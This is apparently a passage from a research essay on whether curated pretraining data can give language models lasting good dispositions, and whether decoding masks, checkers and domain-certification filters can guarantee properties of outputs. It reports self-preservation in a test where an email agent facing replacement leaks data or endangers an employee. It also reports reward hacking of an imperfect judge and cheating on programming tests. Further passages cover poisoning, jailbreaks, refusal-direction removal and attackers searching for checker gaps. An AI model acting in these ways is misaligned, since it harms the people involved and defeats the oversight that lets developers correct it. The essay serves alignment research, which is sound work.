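The stage at which a model first sees data can affect how long it retains what it learned, even if the amount of data stays the same. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in three stages. In one version, they pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on music texts, and finally fine-tuned it on chemistry. Some models also saw part or all of the music data during pretraining.

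Right after the music stage, the models had almost the same loss on music, whether or not they had seen any of it in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen music in pretraining had a clearly lower loss on it. A test at the end of post-training would therefore not have shown the difference.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so the researchers ran a second comparison in which every model saw each music text exactly once. Models that saw all the music in its own stage did best immediately after that stage, but models that saw some of it during pretraining retained more after the chemistry stage. Early exposure also helped in models with a billion parameters, and when the researchers used instructions instead of music.

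Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network. Suppose a feature of the input, x, contributes w₁·w₂·x to the output. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂·x, and the gradient for w₂ to w₁·x. Two consequences follow:

- If both weights are zero, neither can change, so training never develops the feature, however useful it would be.
- If x is zero throughout the new data, neither weight changes, so a feature that already exists survives.

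In this network, music in the pretraining data lets the model develop features that only music uses. Chemistry texts don't activate those features, so fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't change them. If the pretraining data contains no music, the model has to learn music later by adapting features that music shares with other text, and fine-tuning on chemistry then overwrites them. If music makes up a share α of the pretraining data, a feature of strength β in the music data has strength αβ in the full mixture, so a small share of music is enough when β is large.

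Real networks are more complicated than this, and a feature that starts near zero can still grow. The explanation also applies only to accidental forgetting. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove a property will use data that activates the relevant features, and separate features don't protect against that. The experiments measured how well models predict music and instruction texts, so they don't show that an early example of honesty would last longer than a late one.

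### Why tendencies are easier to change

A model can regain missing knowledge only from data, but it can often change a tendency by giving more weight to something it already represents. Storing one birthday out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so storing 10,000 birthdays takes about 85,000 bits. In the simplest case, a tendency depends on a single number. If a model gives a rude reply a probability of 1% and a polite one 99%, raising the rude reply's score by 9.2 swaps the two probabilities.

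Actual tendencies involve more than one number, but the steering experiments suggest that the change needed to alter them can be small, since adding one vector to the activations can alter a model's apparent character. The amounts of data used in the fine-tuning experiments also suggest this. Ji and colleagues reversed a model's tone with at most 2,000 examples, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted fine-tuning after two passes through about 24,000 scientific documents. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

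Filtering has given less protection against unwanted tendencies than against unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from another team that had filtered its pretraining data for harmful content, and found them not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge.

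This would also explain why deletion worked for biology but not for Gemini's habits. Deleting the biology documents left few other sources for the same facts, but the examples that remained after Google DeepMind's deletions were enough for the model to reproduce the habits.

A tendency can be absent from every training document about AI systems and still be easy to add later. A developer could remove every story in which an AI lies, but the model would still learn how people lie from novels, court reports and history books. Fine-tuning would then only have to make the assistant behave more like those people.

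## Can curated pretraining data alone instil a lasting disposition?

Curated pretraining data can change a model's disposition, and part of the change often survives later training. But no experiment has produced a disposition that showed in every test, and some benefits appeared only when post-training matched the curated data. Adding examples of good behaviour has also worked better than removing examples of bad behaviour, so a perfectly clean corpus may not be the right goal.

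### How close to "all" can a corpus get?

Suppose 1% of a trillion-token corpus shows behaviour the developer doesn't want, and a filter removes 99.9% of it. That 1% is 10 billion tokens, so 10 million still get through. That is 20,000 documents of 500 tokens each.

It is also hard to show that a filter is this good. Tice and colleagues wrote a list of terms to filter text about AI out of their training data. They aimed to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled set about AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and accepted many false alarms in exchange. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Even if the 230 documents were a random sample, catching all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the filter misses fewer than about 1.3% of such documents. In the example above, a miss rate of 1.3% would let through 130 million tokens.

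A few documents that slip through curation may be enough to affect a model. *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small number of documents can plant a behaviour in a model, and that this number stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. A developer therefore can't rely on the rest of the data to dilute such documents.

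But attackers write such documents to teach one specific behaviour, whereas the text a filter misses is a mixture. The result therefore doesn't show that 20,000 leftover documents would give a model a bad disposition. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of data is also enough to shape how a model tends to behave.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems

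In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each had about 500 billion tokens of pretraining, mostly web text, and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and only the text about AI differed. One model had the ordinary data, and one had the same data with text about AI filtered out. The other two had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which for one model described AI systems behaving badly ("misaligned") and for the other described AI systems behaving well ("aligned"). These documents made up about 1% of the tokens in each stage.

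The team based the documents on test questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, each offering an AI two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Other language models then wrote thousands of documents per question, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each describes an AI in a similar situation taking one of the actions, with an explanation of why it avoided the other. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, had no matching documents.

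The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. All four had the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. For the last column, a system prompt described the models as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
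|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model with ordinary data had only a slight preference for the aligned action before post-training. The aligned documents created a strong preference, which extended to the textbook questions. After post-training, the gap between these two models was still 25 percentage points.

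Without the system prompt, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 13% of the time after post-training, up from 9% before. Tice and colleagues suggest that the rate rose because their post-training safety data dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than with deception or power-seeking. The aligned documents also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points, depending on when in training they appeared.

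Unexpectedly, the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the model with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the experiment in which toxic training text made it easier to steer the model away from toxicity. But when the team added such documents only near the end of training, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was 42–43%, higher than with ordinary data.

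These questions are a limited test of disposition. The model is given both actions and answers with a letter, so the test measures which action it predicts an AI assistant would choose. In real work, nobody points out the harmful option, and a model may come across it only after many steps. Tice and colleagues chose simple questions partly because their models couldn't handle long tasks with tools. They also trained only one model per variant, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

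The resemblance between the documents and the questions may also explain much of the effect. Midtraining on stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. Much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, so they contain less about how an AI behaves, and they rarely involve the high-stakes choices in the test. The models hardly differed on tests of broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness.

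### Why adding examples worked better than removing them

Filtering left the model with little information about what an AI does when the stakes are high. On the personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to random, and before post-training it scored higher than the unfiltered model on manipulativeness and other dark traits. The aligned documents, by contrast, often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini, replacing unwanted answers changed a trait, but deleting them did not.

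Tice and colleagues also added the aligned documents to the filtered data, so nearly every remaining document about AI showed it behaving well. This is close to a universal property. Before post-training, the model still chose the misaligned action 4% of the time on both sets of questions. After post-training, with the system prompt, it did so on 7% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on the aligned documents without filtering.

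A corpus of only safe documents can make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They then gave every model the same safety training, and afterwards fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded after this fine-tuning.

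| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With text rated 1–3 rewritten in an educational style | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests added | 25.1% |
| With articles explaining why such requests are harmful added | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. The behaviour they tested, refusing dangerous requests, may also be missing from safe documents. A recipe or a history lesson is safe, but it doesn't show anyone refusing such a request. Every document in the corpus could therefore be safe without any of them showing the disposition the developer wanted.

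Maini and colleagues also inserted warning tags into harmful passages during pretraining. Software can then avoid continuations that the model is likely to follow with a tag. When the tags were in the pretraining data, about 8% of attacks succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% when the model first saw the tags during fine-tuning.

### Does it matter when the model sees the examples?

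Tice and colleagues tried adding the aligned documents late, either only during midtraining or only during a billion tokens of further training after midtraining. Either way, the model saw about 500 million tokens of these documents, roughly a tenth of the amount in the main experiment. The table shows how often the model made misaligned choices on the article questions after post-training, with no system prompt.

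| When the model saw the aligned documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Final billion tokens only | 1% | 15% |

Late exposure had a stronger immediate effect, but post-training removed more of it. Even so, the model trained on the documents only at the end did nearly as well as the one trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by training an existing base model on the documents, without repeating pretraining.

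This fits an objection a commenter raised when the team first published its results. The commenter suspected that the effect lasted because of what the documents said, not because the model saw them early, and suggested giving the same documents to a model after ordinary pretraining. The team replied that it wanted to run such tests. It also gave a practical reason for early exposure: developers may want to reserve the last steps of training for improving the model's abilities.

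Stronger evidence for early exposure comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of values for an AI assistant, and had a language model use it to comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment was a short first-person reflection, inserted at a random point after a marker for the assistant. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless. The reflections added only about 0.55% to the training tokens.

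The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. It introduced the reflections from the start for some models and only in midtraining for others, but both groups trained on exactly the same text. The team then post-trained all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant answered in the style of the reflections.

Early exposure made a large difference to the models' values. On moral dilemmas not covered in training, the model trained with reflections from the start favoured the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model, and 18 points less often than a model with no reflections. It also did 14 points better than the midtraining model on the harder questions about the constitution. When asked to trade values off against each other, it put truthfulness and justice first, while the midtraining model and the models without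 reflections put learning and creativity first.

At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, early exposure beat midtraining by only about four points on the dilemmas, so small experiments may underestimate its benefit. But the dilemmas, like Tice and colleagues' questions, offered fixed options. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave each option because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

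Timing mattered less for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. Midtraining alone worked at least as well as early exposure. Minder, Jiao and colleagues had concluded the opposite in a preliminary report on the smaller models, but a reader pointed out that the difference they had found might be due to chance.

The order of good and bad examples can also have effects that don't show up in ordinary samples. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on invented profiles that followed rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The share of rule-breaking profiles rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining for some models and stayed at 40% for others, but the total amount was the same. The team then fine-tuned all the models on profiles that followed every rule.

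When the models wrote freely after fine-tuning, both groups almost never broke a rule. But when a prompt directly triggered a rule, the models that had seen a constant mixture gave rule-breaking answers a higher probability than the other group did. The models that began with mostly correct profiles relied more on a single early layer to check whether a rule applied, which may have made the rule easier to reinforce. It is unclear whether the same happens in large models, but the experiment shows that a model fine-tuned on a universal property can produce ordinary samples that look perfect and still tend to break the property on certain prompts.

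### What later training leaves in place

Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity by fine-tuning their finished models on 728 million tokens of neutral material (multiple-choice questions and Python programming). The models generally stayed as aligned or misaligned as they had been after post-training. In an earlier round with about 120 million tokens, the team's models had moved back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training. Whether models drift back may therefore depend on details of the training.

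Maini and colleagues found larger changes after fine-tuning on mathematics. Immediately after safety training, their models all resisted harmful requests about equally well. The mathematics training nearly quadrupled the success rate of attacks on the model with ordinary pretraining, but raised it only slightly for the model with the full set of safety data.

Chemistry training weakened the values of all of Minder and colleagues' models, though these values remained stronger in the models given early reflections. Every model also became less resistant to harmful requests, and the early reflections gave no clear protection. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought that share back to about 2% and also restored most of the models' values. In this case, a little continued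 safety training protected the models' refusals better than billions of tokens of early reflections did.

The reflections also failed to protect refusals from changes to the model's activations. When the team removed the activation direction associated with refusing, all the models became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. The models with early reflections still had better values than the others. Minder and colleagues suggest that a clearer internal representation of harm may be easier for an attacker to find and remove.

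A value added through midtraining can lose its advantage quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making, and another on about as many questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded each copy's responses to 26 questions about animal welfare.

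| Later training on ordinary instructions | Score after documents | Score after question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage over question-and-answer training had disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary fine-tuning, although the paper's list of contributions describes the gains as surviving it. The comparison also favoured the documents, because they gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

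Concern for humans lasted better. The documents never mentioned people, but a model trained on them scored higher on a separate test of compassion towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after ordinary instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that fine-tuning on example answers greatly reduced compassion for animals, while a short stage of reinforcement learning did not.

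In tests by Tice and colleagues, no version of the pretraining data consistently protected models against later training on harmful examples. They fine-tuned each of their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Every model showed emergent misalignment, in which one narrow bad habit spreads to general misbehaviour. For example, after training on the financial advice, the model with aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

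### A starting point for post-training

The strongest argument for curation is that it affects what a model learns from post-training examples that fit more than one rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two models on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one model on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things.

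The first model later preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted both explanations, so the earlier documents determined which one each model applied elsewhere. Inoculation prompting has a similar effect, but uses an instruction during fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a safety problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, learns that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. They first trained two Qwen models on documents about a specification of good behaviour, including reasons not to fear replacement. They then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations that followed the specification.

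| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone fell far short of the combined result. They also worked better when the specification explained the values behind its rules. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases after training on bare rules, 12% with a longer list of detailed rules, and 2% with the explanations.

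Minder and colleagues found more direct evidence that pretraining can fill gaps in post-training. They removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked the model questions to which that article applied. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, on average. A model without reflections never cited them, because it had never seen them. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% had little effect on the models' values, and the models with early reflections did better at every share.

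### The case that post-training decides

Pretraining can instil a disposition that the finished assistant doesn't show. Post-training has to connect the assistant to the character from pretraining, a link that Minder and colleagues call "persona binding". When they replaced their matched post-training answers with ordinary answers to the same prompts, the advantage of early reflections on the moral dilemmas disappeared. A developer who curates the pretraining data and then uses standard post-training could therefore lose the benefit.

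Enough post-training may also produce the same result without curated documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same level of safety. But with the largest datasets, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them when the conversations included written-out reasoning. Both versions took almost no harmful actions, so a harder test might still show a difference.

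Tice and colleagues' results for other developers' models support the same conclusion. With the system prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, compared with 9% for their own model trained with aligned documents. Without the prompt, the rates were 17% for OLMo 2 and 13% for their model. OLMo 2's pretraining also differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, but it does show that a model can reach a similar score in another way.

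Developers can filter unwanted content out of the pretraining data and also use post-training to teach the intended behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining data. The developers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model on the principles it should follow, and combined it with a copy trained for general abilities.

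The evidence suggests that curating pretraining data works better as a starting point for post-training than as a replacement for it. Curation can reduce the number of examples that post-training needs and influence behaviour in situations those examples don't cover. But later training can weaken that influence, and a small amount of harmful data can overwhelm it.

### The experiment nobody has run

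No study has trained a frontier-scale model on a corpus in which every relevant document shows the intended disposition and then tested it after heavy reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues' filtered corpus with aligned documents comes closest to such a corpus, but their models were small and were not trained with reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues also stopped at fine-tuning on conversations. Li and colleagues used larger models but added only 41 million tokens of documents after ordinary pretraining.

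For a disposition such as honesty, it is unclear which documents are relevant. If documents in which humans lie count too, removing them would cut out much of history and literature. The filtering experiments suggest that a model trained on what remained might not understand dishonesty well enough to avoid it.

Reinforcement learning matters because the model learns from its own answers, which the developer didn't write. If cheating on a programming test earns a high score, the model can learn to cheat even if no document in its pretraining data showed an AI cheating. Minder and colleagues note that AI companies already use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and they describe its effect on persona binding as an open problem.

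Some encouraging evidence comes from a production model. According to a preliminary report by Minder and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on synthetic documents about its constitution, and the resulting improvement in alignment persisted through reinforcement learning. Those documents were added to ordinary training data, so the result doesn't show what a fully curated corpus would do.

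A smaller version of the missing experiment would be affordable, since Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from start to finish costs about $35,000. Researchers could take models pretrained with and without curated data, give them the same long course of reinforcement learning, including tasks that reward cheating, and test them at intervals. They would still have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because the benefit of early reflections grew so much between the two scales that Minder and colleagues tested.

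## What can guarantee a property of the outputs?

Training can make violations rare, but it can't rule them out on every prompt. A developer who needs more certainty can control which outputs leave the system. Software can block invalid tokens as the model writes, check finished outputs, or compare them with the output of a second model. Because this software works outside the model, some of its guarantees hold for every prompt, even if someone changes the model's weights.

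### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding gives zero probability to every token that would break a required format. The developer writes the format as a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a complete valid string, masks all others by setting their probability to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that this is complicated by the mismatch between a model's tokens and the grammar's symbols. One token can contain several symbols or only part of one.

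Suppose the output must have the form {"answer": "…"}, with a whole number between the last two quotation marks, and the task is to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. The model might give "The" a probability of 70%, "Ok" 25% and the opening brace 5%. The mask removes the first two, so the brace gets 100%. The grammar also fixes the rest of the text before the number, then allows only digits followed by the closing symbols. Truncation sampling would have removed the brace first, because it is the least likely of the three.

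The mask can't make the number correct. The equation comes from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), where a model under such a mask answered 27 instead of the correct 14.

Masking guarantees the format itself on every prompt, even after fine-tuning or steering, because it works on whatever probabilities the model produces. However, *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking doesn't ensure that the output ends, and the proof in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) covers only outputs that do. A model that reaches its length limit can leave a brace unclosed. In tests on open models by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*The Format Tax*, 2026), masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Unfinished outputs may explain some of the remaining failures.

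Masking can enforce any rule if software can list the valid next tokens. A mask built from the real street map would have prevented every illegal turn by the Manhattan taxi models, though it wouldn't have helped them find their destinations.

### What masking costs

Masking can distort the model's choice among valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings, and the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. Each valid string should therefore have a probability of 1/17. But both digits are valid at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces it to finish 00000, giving that string a probability of 1/2.

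Özgü and colleagues reduce this distortion with a small model that estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid string. On average, it cut the KL divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five, and generation took at most 25% longer than with masking alone.

Masking can also make answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on turning requests into calendar entries. When only the prompt asked for the format, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With a mask, all were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

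Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from masking itself. Across six open models, Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Reddy and colleagues found the opposite pattern in six models on competition mathematics, where asking for a format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points and masking lowered it by another 9 to 28.

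Much of this difference is probably due to whether the format leaves room for reasoning. Lee and colleagues' formats include a field for reasoning, while the format in Reddy and colleagues' example holds only the final answer, so the mask also stops the model from working through the problem first. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows that answer. At each step, masking divides the correct token's probability by the total probability of the valid tokens. That total is at most 1, so the correct token's probability can't fall.

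Developers can therefore avoid much of the loss in accuracy by letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the final answer. When Reddy and colleagues let a one-billion-parameter model write an unconstrained draft first, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 15% to 39%. The format guarantee then covers only the final answer.

### Checking finished outputs

Some properties are hard to check until the output is complete. For example, the only way to find out whether a program works may be to run it. In these cases, the operator can generate an output, check it, and try again if it fails.

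If the checker is exact, the system can't return an invalid output, whatever the prompt and however the model's weights have been changed. Rejecting whole outputs also preserves the relative probabilities of the valid ones, so each of the 17 binary strings would get its correct probability of 1/17. But retrying takes extra computation. If 20% of a model's outputs are valid, the system needs five attempts on average, and if the model always fails on a prompt, the system can never return an answer.

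Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose a share p of the model's outputs is valid, and the checker accepts a share τ of the valid outputs and a share f of the violations. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses this formula for the share of accepted outputs that are valid:

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

If 10% of a model's outputs are violations, and a checker accepts 95% of valid outputs and 5% of violations, then out of 1,000 outputs it accepts 855 of the 900 valid ones and 5 of the 100 violations. The violation rate among accepted outputs is 5 in 860, or about 0.6%. With the same checker, that rate is much higher on prompts that produce more violations.

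| Violations before checking | Violations among accepted outputs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 84% |

More attempts make it less likely that the system returns nothing, but they don't lower these rates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that some weaker models could not match GPT-4o on programming tasks even with unlimited attempts, because wrong programs sometimes passed the tests used to check them.

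An imperfect checker could still provide a guarantee if someone proved that, on every prompt, it accepts at most a share f of the violations. The probability of releasing a violation would then be at most f for one attempt and at most T × f for T attempts. But developers usually measure f on a sample of outputs, and an attacker can look for violations that the checker tends to miss.

Checkers' measured error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. In a software benchmark, for 28.5% of sampled tasks, an attacker that kept trying found an incorrect code change that passed the tests.

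A second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same violations as the first. If two checkers each missed 5% of violations independently, only 0.25% would get past both. But Iyengar reports that about a third of wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models used as judges.

The measured error rate may also stop applying after the model is modified, because a model can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge tended to accept phrases that sounded like the start of an argument. After reinforcement learning with that judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

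### Using a model trained on one subject as a filter

Domain certification comes closest to a guarantee drawn from uniform training data. It limits how likely a chatbot is to give any particular off-topic answer. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, combine a large general model, L, with a small guide model, G, that they train from scratch only on text about the intended subject. The method works as follows:

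1. L generates an answer y to the prompt x.
2. Software computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same text without seeing the prompt.
3. The system returns the answer if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T attempts in total, and then declines to answer.

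The bound follows from the third step. An answer can pass only if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), so the chance that L generates it and the system accepts it is at most 2^(kN) · G(y) on each attempt. If M is the complete system, adding up the attempts gives

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks. Suppose k is 5, the system makes one attempt, and an off-topic answer has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, G(y) is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the limit is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 2⁻³, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict that answer.

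This guarantee comes from the acceptance rule, so it holds for any guide, even an untrained one. It also holds for any version of the large model L, including a fine-tuned one, as long as the software uses that version's probabilities. Training the guide on one subject makes the limit useful, because the guide then tends to give off-topic text a very low probability. Nobody has proved that it does this for all off-topic text, but software can compute G(y), and therefore the limit, for any answer y.

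The limit also applies to each answer separately, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. The limits for all off-topic answers of N tokens add up to T · 2^(kN) times the guide's own probability of producing such an answer. In the example, that probability would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the total to be below 1, and a limit of 1 or more on a probability rules nothing out. Proving this from the guide's training data would mean proving that a model trained only on valid text almost never produces a violation, which is the original problem in a much harder form.

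Emde and colleagues therefore compute the limit for a sample of off-topic answers and report the highest one. In their medical test, L was Llama 3 8B, and the guide was a 184-million-parameter model trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The off-topic sample came from a general question-answering dataset. To keep the limit at or below 10⁻⁵ for every answer in that sample, the system had to reject 15% of valid medical answers.

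Stricter limits make the filter reject more correct answers. Without certification, the large model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When correct answers counted only if the filter also accepted them, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

The filter can't check whether an answer suits the question, because the guide doesn't receive the prompt. In Emde and colleagues' example of a tax chatbot, "once a year" is a sensible answer about filing a tax report but terrible advice about how often to shower, and the guide may accept it in both cases. A small guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the method can keep a model on topic without making its answers true or well-intentioned.

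### What a clean test can establish

Developers can also measure how often the model's unaltered outputs violate the property. If n independent samples contain no violations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n on the violation rate, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 samples, the limit is 0.1%.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no violations in n samples, which is (1 − r)ⁿ if the true violation rate is r. With a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 samples, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A higher rate would make seeing no violations even less likely. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million samples with no violations.

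A small test therefore can't guarantee a low error rate, even if it finds no errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that 25 samples without an error could not certify an error rate below 10% at this level of confidence. A model with an error rate of exactly 10% would produce 25 samples without an error about 7% of the time.

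The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every violation. If it misses 20% of them, 3,000 samples without a detected violation support a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If a developer uses the test results to fix the model, the next test needs new prompts, because the model may now do better on the old prompts than on others.

Testing gives a statistical guarantee about average behavior. It covers only the distribution the test prompts came from and the model and settings the developer tested, so it no longer applies after the model is fine-tuned or steered. If one prompt in a million triggers a violation, 3,000 random prompts have only a 0.3% chance of including one, but an attacker can search for such a prompt and then use it every time. In the chess experiments, a model that rarely broke the rules in ordinary games often broke them against an opponent that tried to make it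 do so.

### Properties without a checker

All these methods need some way to recognise a violation, and nobody has an exact checker for honesty or good intent. The same false statement can be a lie or a mistake, depending on what the model represents as true. Likewise, a helpful answer can come from a model that would behave badly in another situation.

Developers can check a narrower property, such as whether a quotation appears in the source that the model cites, but the guarantee then covers only that property. This limit applies even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

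Masks, checkers and guides also work only while the operator controls generation. As with watermarking software, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.
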